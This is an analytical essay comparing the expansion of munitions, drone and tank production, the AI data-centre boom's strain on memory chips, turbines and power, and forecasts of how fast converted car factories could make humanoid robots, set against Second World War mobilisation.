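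Replacing the 1,500 or more missing Patriot missiles would take over six years at 20 a month, but about nine months at 2,000 a year if every missile went to American forces. Nearly all of the wait comes from the time needed to expand production.

Solid rocket motors and seekers (the sensors that guide an interceptor to its target) have the longest lead times. Northrop Grumman and L3Harris dominate the American supply of rocket motors. The Pentagon agreed in January to put $1 billion into L3Harris's missile business, and Anduril, a newer arms company, planned to make up to 6,000 smaller motors a year by the end of 2026. BAE Systems agreed in March to quadruple its output of THAAD seekers, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Wants GM, Ford To Build Weapons As Iran War Drains Stockpiles*. In October Lockheed Martin, which makes both the THAAD and PAC-3 interceptors, placed a seven-year, $14.7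 billion order with Boeing for PAC-3 seekers, according to American Machinist's *Lockheed Sends $14.7B to Boeing for Missile Seekers* (2026).

CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* finds meaningful progress but reports that manufacturing lead times for the main missiles are still 25 to 51 months. It notes that munitions contracts have risen 330 percent since 2010 and that contracts with firms from outside the traditional arms industry have doubled since 2015, but these trends began long before Hegseth announced the new policy in November 2025, so they are weak evidence of its effect. The signed agreements are better evidence because they commit suppliers to particular volumes, though they depend on Congress voting the money each year.

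The Pentagon has also had trouble deciding what it needs. Congress's auditors found that no plan connects missile production and funding to military requirements (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). In August the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave companies 21 days to propose faster schedules for 16 critical programmes. Nearly four weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon had not said how many companies had replied.

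### Ukraine's drones

The drone that has changed the war in Ukraine most is the first-person-view drone, or FPV, a small quadcopter that usually carries a warhead. A pilot wearing video goggles flies it into the target. Each one costs a few hundred dollars. At first, volunteers assembled them in flats and garages from parts ordered online. Ukraine's government counted seven domestic drone makers before the invasion and about 500 by late 2024.

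Ukraine's Defence Ministry said its monthly deliveries of FPVs rose from about 20,000 at the beginning of 2024 to 200,000 a year later. At that rate, deliveries doubled in under four months. Officials put output of all drones at more than 2 million in 2024, and planned to buy about 4.5 million FPVs in 2025. These are government claims, but the daily use of drones at the front leaves little doubt about the scale.

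An FPV drone consists of a carbon-fibre frame, four electric motors with propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio link and a small circuit board that controls flight. Chinese factories already made all of these in large numbers for hobbyists who raced drones, so Ukrainian makers didn't have to build specialised plants or wait for machine tools. They needed workers who could solder, a way to attach a warhead, and money. The first warheads were often grenades that the army already had.

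Rule changes also helped. In 2023 the government dropped import duties and value-added tax on drone parts and let makers earn profits of up to 25 percent. Army units bought drones directly from workshops and reported faults within days. Makers could get a new version to the front within weeks because they had no expensive dies to replace or lengthy certification to repeat.

Watling and Reynolds estimated in 2025 that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets because of jamming, bad weather or faults, but that small drones still caused most of the losses of Russian equipment. An army can accept a failure rate in a $500 drone that would be ruinous in a $4 million interceptor.

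Ukraine's speed in producing drones depended on Chinese industry, which also supplied Russia. China restricted drone exports in 2023 and tightened its rules on exporting parts in 2024. Ukrainian companies then began making more of their own frames, circuit boards and motors, and in March 2025 one of them, Vyriy, delivered 1,000 drones that it said used only Ukrainian-made parts. The motors still need strong rare-earth magnets, and China makes over 90 percent of these magnets, according to CSIS.

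The United States wants to buy drones in large numbers without using Chinese parts. Its Drone Dominance programme, launched in December 2025, has $1.1 billion to buy about 300,000 drones by the end of 2027. That is roughly $3,700 each, several times the Ukrainian price, although the average covers different types of drone and the budget may include other costs. Some of the difference must be the cost of building a new supply chain, since Ukraine could order from an existing one.

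### The Pentagon's approach to car makers

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior defence officials had asked General Motors, Ford, GE Aerospace and the truck maker Oshkosh whether they could quickly shift factories and workers to military production. The talks had begun before the war with Iran. Officials were interested in munitions, missiles and equipment for shooting down drones. A Pentagon official confirmed the push in Fox Business' *Trump administration taps automakers to boost weapons production in WWII-style push*. GE Aerospace and Oshkosh already sold engines and trucks to the armed forces, so the shift would be bigger for the two car makers. The government did not invoke the Defense Production Act, under which it could have placed compulsory orders.

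Officials asked the companies about obstacles, including contracting rules and the bidding process. Tom Karako of CSIS said in TRT World's *Why is US going back to World War II era* that firms would not repurpose their production lines without clear funding for several years. Car companies had raised a similar objection in 1940, when defence contracts looked risky and cars were selling well.

Byron Winn, a consultant, argues in *Why Automakers Can’t Easily Pivot to Weapons Production* (Manufacturing Business Technology) that converting car factories to weapons production is harder now than in the 1940s. Car makers then owned much of their supply chain, while today's depend on several layers of suppliers around the world. He expects shortages of explosives, rocket motors, castings and computer chips, and long certification delays.

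Winn is probably right about explosives and certification, but he understates how hard conversion was in the 1940s. Detroit's carmakers lacked most of the tools they needed for aircraft engines and relied heavily on new plants. A network of outside suppliers can also be an advantage. In 2020, General Motors used its network to find the parts for a ventilator in just over a week.

General Motors moved first, when its defence subsidiary announced a partnership with Lockheed Martin in June 2026. On 6 August the two signed a contract for housings, structural parts of the PAC-3 interceptor. The first batch arrived 22 days later, according to Military Times' *Lockheed Martin gets first batch of Patriot interceptor parts from General Motors* (2026). Lockheed said such parts traditionally take months or years. General Motors used casting and machining equipment it already had, and its engineers had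 probably started before the contract, so the work likely took longer than 22 days. The companies did not say how many housings were in the batch. Getting housings sooner does not shorten the wait for seekers or rocket motors.

Ford took a smaller step in July, when the Army gave it, GM Defense and BC Customs contracts initially worth $3.33 million each to develop prototypes of a troop-carrying vehicle. Ford has long preferred to sell the armed forces vehicles close to its commercial models, and it said in November that it had discussed supplying military vehicles and other defence products (Gomes, 2026, *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles*).

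Also in November, the Wall Street Journal reported talks with General Motors, Ford and the Canadian parts maker Magna about supplying parts to specialised drone companies. General Motors was considering making motors about the size of those in lawnmowers. The Pentagon estimated that the military drone market could reach $20 billion to $30 billion a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Detroit Goes To War?*, but the companies had not signed any production agreement. Asianet Newsable's *Pentagon Reportedly Taps GM, Ford To Strengthen Drone Production* says that car executives gave mixed replies because their companies might lose money on cheap, expendable drones.

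They also worried about their reputation, swings in military demand and annual votes in Congress. A new four-star command is meant to reassure them by combining orders. Previously, the Pentagon had six processes, each with different specifications, for developing a single type of one-way attack drone, according to Newsbomb's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Journal's report. A Navy SEAL helping to set up the programme said there had to be enough money to justify converting a factory.

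General Motors reportedly hopes to double its defence revenue to more than $2 billion within a few years, which would be about 1 percent of its sales. It is taking on defence work while still making cars, as the industry did in 1941 before the government stopped car production.

### A German train factory turned to tanks

In Görlitz, on Germany's border with Poland, a factory that built railway carriages now makes parts for armoured vehicles. The French train maker Alstom was giving up the plant and agreed in February 2025 to sell it to KNDS, a Franco-German tank maker. OKDiario's *Goodbye to trains* reports that KNDS expected to keep 350 to 400 of about 700 workers.

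By the end of June 2026, about 16 months after the agreement, KNDS had converted more than half of the plant's 70,000 square metres. According to Forsal.pl's *Były pociągi, są czołgi. Błyskawiczna transformacja zakładów na granicy z Polską*, the plant was making hulls and turret housings for the Leopard 2 tank and modules for the Boxer armoured vehicle. It had also finished its 40th armoured cabin for army trucks, which it sent to Munich for painting. The old plant suited the new work unusually well because railway carriages and tank hulls both need large halls, heavy cranes and skilled welders.

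Even so, onvista's *KNDS will Beschäftigtenzahl in Görlitz Schritt für Schritt erhöhen* (2026) reports that the plant had only 300 workers and would reach full capacity in 2029, at least 46 months after the agreement. American car-engine factories that converted to aircraft engines in the 1940s took about 23 months on average. KNDS has invested about €100 million and is adding products one at a time, as orders require, so the long schedule doesn't show how quickly the plant could convert in an emergency. The converted plant produced usable parts in little more than a year, long before it was due to reach full capacity.

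European car makers are also moving into arms. Renault announced in January 2026 that it would work with the French firm Turgis Gaillard to produce a long-range drone, the Chorus, at its Le Mans plant, according to Excélsior's *El Pentágono mantiene conversaciones con GM y Ford sobre drones militares*.

### Why output grew slowly

Arms makers usually blame uncertain orders for slow expansion. A $500 million plant that made 30,000 shells a month and earned $150 on each would bring in $54 million a year and take more than nine years to pay for itself. If the war ended after three years, the owner would lose most of the investment unless a government had promised to keep buying. Until 2026 the Pentagon bought most munitions a year at a time.

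Firms with a reliable buyer have built quickly. Rheinmetall broke ground on a shell plant at Unterlüß in northern Germany in February 2024, with the German government promising long-term purchases, and opened it 18 months later, planning to reach 350,000 shells a year in 2027. But the Mesquite plant had a firm order and $469 million of public money, and it produced nothing usable. Uncertain orders explain why many companies started late, but much less of what went wrong after the money arrived.

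The loss of suppliers and skills explains more of those later delays. The United States had one arsenal for large gun barrels, no TNT plant and two main makers of rocket motors. At Mesquite, the Army accepted the contractor's plan to adapt machines made for an older shell because those machines were already available. Russia had kept more of its Soviet-era ammunition plants and large stocks of old shells, and its output rose much faster. But its state-owned arms firms were sure of orders from the beginning, so either explanation could account for the faster growth.

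Complexity slows production of the most advanced weapons. Northrop Grumman had delivered only 180 of 11,947 planned rounds of a new tank shell by July 2026, according to UA.News' *US Army received only 1.5% of planned new tank rounds*. The round has a programmable fuze, and investigators reported problems with its reliability. American output of the 155 mm shell, a much simpler product, has also missed its target by almost two thirds.

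The number of parts that only one or two firms can make seems to matter most. An FPV drone has few parts, and Ukrainian workshops could buy each of them from many Chinese factories. An interceptor needs a seeker and a rocket motor that only a few companies make, and an M795 shell needs forging equipment designed for its body. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the American armed forces got more than 16,000 mine-resistant trucks within three years by simplifying their requirements, using existing designs and ordering from several companies.

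The Pentagon is now trying something similar with missiles. It plans to buy nearly 27,000 cruise missiles over five years at about $218,000 each, and has agreements with four companies for another 10,000 between 2027 and 2029. These missiles are simpler than a Tomahawk, but they still need engines, explosives and guidance parts, some of which may come from the same overstretched suppliers. By mid-2026 none of these cheaper missiles was in production.

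## The data-centre boom as a redirection of industry without war

Arms makers after 2022 often held back because they doubted that governments would keep ordering. The companies that build data centres for AI needed no government orders, because they were buying for themselves and had the money. Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That equals about 2.3 percent of American GDP, compared with 3.1 percent for American defence in 2025.

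| | Capital spending of the four companies ($ billion) | As a percentage of US GDP | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 150 | 0.5 | |
| 2024 | about 250 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 2025 | about 410 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 720–740 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The percentages show the size of the effort and are not exact shares of American output, because the companies build some data centres abroad and import many of their chips. Amazon also builds warehouses, and only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to its cloud-computing division. But the table leaves out other large builders, such as Oracle and SpaceX. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

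At the latest growth rate, data-centre spending doubles in about 14 months. American tank output doubled about every eight months between 1941 and 1943, and defence spending reached 43 percent of GDP, so the boom is slower and far smaller than the wartime effort. Relative to the economy, it is still more than twenty times as large as the vaccine contracts of 2020.

Investors set the limit on this spending. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies spent $497 billion in cash, almost all of the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. They are now borrowing heavily, and their market value fell by almost $900 billion after they published their third-quarter results. Even so, Bank of America thinks large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion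 in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

### Memory chips

Every computer needs DRAM, the working memory that holds data while a processor uses it. AI processors need a faster type, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked and connected vertically. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 percent of the world's DRAM, and they cut ordinary chips and HBM from the same kind of silicon wafer. They can therefore add stacking equipment to an existing plant to make HBM, without building a new plant.

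When a manufacturer switches wafers from conventional DRAM to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), ordinary buyers lose more memory than AI companies gain. TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026) reports that HBM takes three times the wafer area of conventional DRAM per unit of memory. Suppose a company processes 100 wafers a day, 80 for conventional DRAM and 20 for HBM, and gets 3 units of memory from each conventional wafer and 1 from each HBM wafer. It makes 240 units of conventional DRAM and 20 of HBM. If it switches 10 wafers to HBM, it makes 210 and 30. Conventional DRAM output falls by an eighth and total output by 8 percent, although the company still processes 100 wafers a day.

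The memory industry is going through something close to a wartime redirection. A Samsung executive said in September that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could make up nearly 30 percent of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 percent in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Data centres also use a lot of ordinary DRAM, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* projects that they will take about 70 percent of world memory output in 2026.

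Memory makers switch production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it earns more. Engadget puts its price advantage at roughly 30 percent, which probably refers to revenue per wafer. It can't be the difference per gigabyte, because a wafer of HBM would then bring in less than half as much as a wafer of ordinary memory. The advantage shrinks as ordinary memory becomes more expensive, so high prices eventually discourage further conversion.

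Ordinary memory has become much more expensive. The price of a basic DRAM chip for laptops reached $27.50 in October 2026, more than double the price a year earlier and the nineteenth monthly record in a row, according to Rojas (2026) in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*. Some other memory chips cost ten times as much as a year before, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Hong Kong shops that used to charge HK$300 to HK$400 for 16 gigabytes now charge HK$1,500, according to *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026).

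Makers of phones and computers have lost the most. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, attributes a fall of nearly 20% in shipments of phone processors to the price of memory. The American government ordered a cut of similar size in car production in May 1941, but this fall came from prices rather than a government order. The loss falls mainly on buyers of cheap devices, because memory makes up a larger share of the cost of those devices. Li (2026), in *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers*, finds the premium brands pulling further ahead.

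Paying more does not guarantee delivery. W5 Technologies, which makes communications equipment for the American armed forces, ordered servers months ahead of a deadline. In late May 2026 the supplier said the servers were on their way, but days later it diverted them to a "more important order". W5 found replacements from three smaller manufacturers for an extra $2,000 plus the cost of testing. Most American defence contracts carry a priority rating, so probably either nobody passed the rating on to the supplier or the supplier ignored it.

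New factories will not bring much relief from the memory shortage before 2028. Counterpoint Research, a market-analysis firm, expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 percent a year. SK Hynix has already sold its output through 2029. A new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to build, and memory makers have been slow to start because past booms ended in gluts. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* notes that they began cutting conventional DRAM production in 2024 to avoid another glut. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, also blames the shortage on producers deliberately limiting output to put profit ahead of volume.

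American machine-tool makers had the same fear of overexpansion in 1940, so Washington paid for plants itself. Private buyers now do something similar. Citi's semiconductor analyst says that memory makers want contracts of up to five years, with customers paying 25 to 30 percent in advance or sharing the cost of factories. Such offers no longer give a buyer an advantage. According to a fund manager who spoke to Elon Musk, Musk offered Samsung financing guarantees for new plants, and its chairman replied that everyone else was offering the same.

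### Gas turbines and transformers

Data-centre builders in the United States often want their own gas-fired power stations because the grid can't connect them soon enough. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market for large gas turbines, which burn gas to spin generators. Worldwide turbine orders rose from 58 gigawatts in 2024 to 100 in 2025, according to *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (The Vanguard USA). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

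Factories can make only 60 to 70 gigawatts of turbines a year, according to Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. If customers order 100 gigawatts a year and factories deliver 65, the backlog grows by 35 gigawatts each year, adding more than six months to the wait. The average lead time rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, and in the United States it had reached six years by November 2026.

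GE Vernova's firm orders and reservations show the same rush, rising from 62 gigawatts in the company's results for September 2025 to 122 a year later, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street*. Even at the 30 gigawatts a year that the company hopes to reach by 2030, 122 gigawatts is about four years of work. Customers pay to reserve a place in the queue, and the company is selling places for 2032.

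AI is only partly responsible for the shortage. The investment bank Jefferies estimates demand from American data centres at nearly 17 gigawatts in 2026, about a sixth of world orders. Without that demand, orders would still exceed what the factories can make, because utilities are replacing old power stations and industry is using more electricity. Data centres can pay more than most utilities. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50 percent above the 2025 level, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. Customer-owned rural electricity cooperatives have turned to refurbished machines.

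Jefferies expects the world's capacity to build gas turbines to reach about 87 gigawatts in 2028, while demand may be 129 gigawatts. GE Vernova's chief executive said about 80 percent of the equipment for the company's expansion would be in place by the end of 2027, but that new machines take another six to twelve months to reach planned output, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. Turbine makers are therefore waiting for machine tools, as aircraft makers did in 1941.

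Transformers, which raise or lower the voltage of electricity, were in short supply before the AI boom. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for large ones at 128 weeks in mid-2025, and prices had risen by 77 percent since 2019. Data centres joined a queue of utilities replacing old equipment, and ordered $900 million of GE Vernova's electrical equipment in roughly the first nine months of 2025, up from $600 million in all of 2024, according to Utility Dive. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). GE Vernova expects the transformer factories it bought in February 2026 to raise output substantially in 2028.

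### Electricity and construction workers

Households and small firms compete with data centres for electricity. The grid operator PJM, which serves about 67 million people from Illinois to New Jersey, holds auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available in a future year. The price per megawatt-day was $29 for the year beginning in June 2024. It rose to $270 for the following year and $333 for the year beginning in June 2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributed most of the rise to $270 to data centres.

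The $333 was a ceiling that PJM had agreed with state governors to protect customers. Even at that price, the auction fell 6.6 gigawatts short of the supply PJM wanted. A higher price might have brought in a little more, but nobody could have built a large gas plant in time, because the wait for turbines was several years. Much of the extra money went to the owners of existing power stations.

Idle power stations can return sooner, though restarting one can still take years. In September 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019. The reactor's owner planned to restart it in 2028 and later moved the date to 2027, about three years after the contract was signed.

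The evidence on construction workers is thinner. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, estimated that the American building industry needed 349,000 extra workers in 2026, but its members benefit from worries about a shortage. Skillit, a recruitment firm, found that workers on data-centre sites earned nearly a third more than those on other sites in 2025. That premium must draw electricians and pipefitters away from housing, hospitals and factories, though nobody seems to have measured how many of those projects it has delayed. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so apprentices who started in 2025 will qualify around 2030.

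### Converted factories, mines and engines

The fastest large AI site to be built used an existing building. In 2024 xAI filled a closed Electrolux cooker factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 AI processors, which it says took 122 days. The factory already had its shell, floor and road access, and the processors are finished products that workers install in racks. The job was much closer to fitting out a warehouse than to converting a car plant to make aircraft engines. Electricity was the difficult part, because the local grid could at first supply only a fraction of what xAI needed. The company brought in gas turbines on trailers.

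The developer Crusoe began a new site for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and its first buildings were working about 15 months later. Crusoe planned to finish all eight buildings, with 1.2 gigawatts of power, in mid-2026. That would be about 24 months, compared with 31 for the average new aircraft plant in the war. The comparison favours the data centre, because the 24 months leave out the years it took to build the plants in Asia that made its processors.

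| Site | Earlier use | Decision or start | First operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Tennessee (xAI) | Cooker factory | Spring 2024 | Summer 2024 | 4 |
| Abilene, Texas (Crusoe) | None, new construction | June 2024 | September 2025 | 15 |
| Helios, Texas (Galaxy) | Bitcoin mine | March 2025 | First half of 2026 (plan) | 10–15 |
| Glendale, Kentucky (Ford) | Car-battery plant | December 2025 | By mid-2027 (plan) | 18 |
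| Tongluo, Taiwan (Micron) | Another company's chip plant | January 2026 | Second half of 2027 (plan) | 18–23 |

Bitcoin mines are warehouses full of computers that earn cryptocurrency by doing calculations. Data-centre developers badly want their approved grid connections, which supply hundreds of megawatts. The buildings are much less useful, because mining computers sit in simple sheds with fans and can stop whenever electricity is expensive, whereas AI processors need liquid cooling and reliable power. Developers therefore keep the land and the connection and rebuild most of the rest, at perhaps ten times the original mine's cost per megawatt.

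Rebuilding also brings ordinary construction delays. In June 2024 the mining company Core Scientific agreed to convert 200 megawatts of its sites for the cloud company CoreWeave, starting in the first half of 2025. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because a developer was late, and press reports traced the delay to Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas.

Ford's Kentucky plant made batteries for electric cars, which had sold badly. In December 2025 the company decided to make large storage batteries there for data centres and electricity grids. It laid off the 1,600 workers, set aside about $2 billion, and promised the first output within 18 months. In August 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank took over a former General Motors car plant at Lordstown, Ohio, where it wants to make data-centre equipment with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. General Motors had stopped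 making cars there in 2019, so the plant was available, unlike Detroit's plants in 1940.

Engineers are converting retired aircraft engines, which are gas turbines, to drive generators. In April 2026, Crusoe ordered 13 such machines, with a total output of 650 megawatts, from the American firm ProEnergy. *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that xAI has installed eight converted engines. Used turbines are also selling fast. A dealer told Reuters that two small ones sold for $12.5 million, when new ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive. These machines help individual buyers, but there are too few to shorten the queue for new turbines much, and analysts doubt that converted jet engines suit years of continuous use.

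### Prices compared with priority ratings

Prices avoid the fault that ruined priority ratings in 1942, because buyers have to pay more to be served first. Planners don't need to know which uses matter least, because the buyers who value the chips least drop out. This also lets prices start redirecting production quickly. Memory makers were converting lines to HBM before any government had noticed a shortage.

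But the buyers with the most money don't always have the most urgent need, as W5's servers show. Prices also don't ensure that parts arrive together. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company might have AI chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, a claimant that lacked steel had to cut its programme before ordering the rest of the parts, whereas Microsoft has to guess what its suppliers will deliver.

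High prices also reward hoarding. Apacer, a Taiwanese maker of flash drives, has borrowed money to buy chips whenever they become available. One American company needed five days to approve a payment for memory modules, and by then the broker had raised the price by 50 percent. Each buyer who stocks up for safety makes the shortage worse for the others, as contractors did when they ordered scarce metals early.

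Higher prices cannot speed up construction much either. They raise profits that pay for new factories, but those factories still take years to build. If buyers double their spending on memory in a year while output rises by 22 percent, the average price must rise by 64 percent (2 divided by 1.22). Less than a quarter of the extra money buys more chips at the old price, and the rest goes to higher prices. Part of the roughly $730 billion in the 2026 forecasts therefore reflects higher prices, so the growth in spending overstates the growth in computers and power stations.

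### Local opposition and other brakes

Opposition to data centres has grown with the boom. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the next three months. Residents complain about noise, water use and electricity bills. In Memphis, residents and civil rights groups objected to pollution from xAI's turbines, which had run without air permits. The county approved 15 of the turbines in 2025. Developers of blocked projects often move to another town, so the totals overstate the effect on national capacity.

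State governments can do more. In 2025 Texas passed a law that lets the grid operator cut off new large users in an emergency. By late that year, large users had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met. Many of the requests were speculative, because developers apply in several places and build in one. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals. Developers had favoured the state because it connected them quickly, so the pause matters more than a similar one elsewhere would. The pause probably won't affect spending for some time, since companies are still paying for sites that already have approval.

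dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* reports that by October some other American regions had also stopped building new data centres. In November GE Vernova's shares fell at one point by a fifth, as investors doubted the technology companies' plans and worried about a political halt to construction, according to *GE Vernova Aktie*. In 1942 no president could have halted bomber plants over local objections. A privately funded redirection needs the continuing consent of investors, landowners and voters, and any of them could stop it before the new turbine factories are finished.

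### What could be switched to another purpose

If the boom stopped, or if a government wanted its resources for something else, some of its assets would be much more useful than others. Alphabet says about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the other three companies divide their spending similarly, about $255 billion of the 2026 total is going into buildings, cooling and power equipment, and about $475 billion into machines that will be obsolete by the early 2030s.

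An AI processor can change tasks within hours, but it can only compute, so it cannot forge a shell body. A military could use it to analyse satellite images, design weapons or train software for drones. It is poorly suited to the simulations that weapons laboratories run, because these need high precision and AI chips gain much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic.

Chip plants are somewhat more flexible than the chips they make. A memory line that has moved to HBM can move back to ordinary DRAM, because both use the same wafers and most of the same machines. Phone makers, car makers and arms makers would benefit, probably within months. The factories that make AI processors can also make other advanced chips. But a chip plant can only make chips, and many guided weapons rely on older chips that an advanced plant isn't set up to make.

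Electricity has the widest range of uses of the new assets. A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14.5 megawatt-hours, so that power could produce about 600,000 tonnes, close to the roughly 670,000 tonnes that American smelters made in 2024. Aircraft makers depend on aluminium, but a government that took over the power would still have to build a smelter, which takes years.

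A government trying to mobilise industry may also find that the data-centre boom has taken over old plants it could have restarted. In February 2026 the bitcoin company TeraWulf bought a closed aluminium smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, for its land and its 480-megawatt grid connection. The smelter had been a main American source of the high-purity aluminium used in military aircraft. Restarting it would have been much faster than building a new one.

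Turbine factories could help arms makers more directly. Like jet-engine plants, they need precision castings, heat-resistant coatings and alloys containing scarce metals such as rhenium and hafnium. The two industries compete for these supplies in peacetime, and the Oak Ridge workshop listed shortages of materials and skilled casting workers. In a war, foundries that had expanded to supply power stations could switch to making jet-engine blades, though each new part would need its own moulds, tests and certification.

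Data centres have strong floors, security and a large power supply, which would be useful for arms production, but most lack the cranes and high ceilings that tank or missile assembly needs. Drone or electronics work would fit more easily once the racks were out. Electricians, pipefitters and site managers could move to arms plants without retraining as soon as employers had work for them, because an arms plant needs the same wiring, pipework and cooling in its first year of construction. The Abilene site alone employed more than 6,000 people at its height.

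## Estimates of how fast car factories could make robots

If AI could control robots well enough to do most manual work, robots might attract far more money than data centres have. Several writers expect car factories to make these robots, as they made tanks and aircraft engines in the 1940s. Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Forecasts range from a few million to a billion robots a year three to five years after demand takes off.

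### A billion robots by weight

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a 2025 essay, reaches the billion by comparing weights. Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from world output of about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted plants handled half as much weight as before, they could make

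135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 = 0.84 billion robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks converted plants might reach that figure in under five years. He presents it as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible it is.

Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car plant could make, because much of a car's weight is steel body panels, and neither the panels nor the presses that stamp them are much use in making robots. Floor space may be a better guide. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a factory can make 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, compared with about 0.1 vehicles in a car plant. At those densities, the world's car plants cover about 900 million square feet and could make 81 million robots a year if they all converted. At Todd's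 50 percent efficiency, they could make about 40 million, a twentieth of his estimate.

The density estimate is also uncertain. It rests on a small American factory, Agility's RoboFab, which aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year but was making only 150 to 500. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60 percent of its target. Tesla's plans imply much denser production. The company is installing a line for a million robots a year in Fremont, California, where it had capacity for 100,000 Model S and Model X cars. At that ratio of ten robots per car, half of the world's car capacity would yield 450 million robots, about half of Todd's figure. His estimate could therefore be roughly right if Tesla reaches its design capacity, but the company is far from doing so.

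### Tenfold growth every year

Todd put output at about 10,000 humanoids a year when he wrote. Going from there to a billion in five years takes a tenfold rise every year. At a growth factor of g, the time needed is

years = ln 100,000 / ln g.

By Denain and Rivière's count, American fighter output grew 2.8-fold a year during the war. At that pace, it would take 11 years to reach a billion robots. Synthetic rubber, the fastest of their cases, grew 4.65-fold a year over four years, and at that pace it would still take seven and a half years. Todd himself notes that if car plants can't be used and output only doubles each year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, reaching a billion would take 17 years.

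Kokotajlo, of AI 2027, defended the five-year figure in an online reply to Todd. He imagined a repeat of the Second World War in which everyone believed humanoid robots were the key to victory. After a quick look at the data, he said combat aircraft output rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. From this he guessed that robot output might rise from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years.

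His description of the war doesn't support that guess. If output rose tenfold in each of the first two years, which is faster than he described, and then doubled in each of the next three, it would reach 8 million in the fifth year, less than 1 percent of a billion. Todd replied that American industry had not quite managed tenfold growth for five years in a row, but he thought profit margins of 90 to 99 percent on early robots would be an enormous incentive.

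Todd and Kokotajlo both expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, to speed up the expansion. Todd guesses that it could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, which would cut the 11 years above to between 13 months and five and a half years. Kokotajlo guessed that it would take about one year from the arrival of superintelligence to reach a billion robots a year. The answer therefore depends on the size of the speed-up, and the wartime record contains no evidence about that.

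AI 2027 is far more cautious than his reply. In the story, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and the United States and China then set up special economic zones where officials waive most regulations and an AI plans production. Displaced workers move there for very high pay, and the AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct them through each step of building the factories. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and his co-authors compare this to the conversion of car plants in the war, except that superintelligences run the process.

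A million a month is 12 million a year, about an eightieth of what Kokotajlo guessed in his reply. That is still about 60 times the humanoid output that Denain and Rivière project for the end of 2027, so production would have to rise that much within a single year. But the scenario includes various types of robots, and simple ones are much easier to make. Factories already made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners.

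### Growth before and after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière wanted to know how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became useful for a huge range of work. They assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Their starting point is output in 2025 and its trend since 2022:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time (months) |
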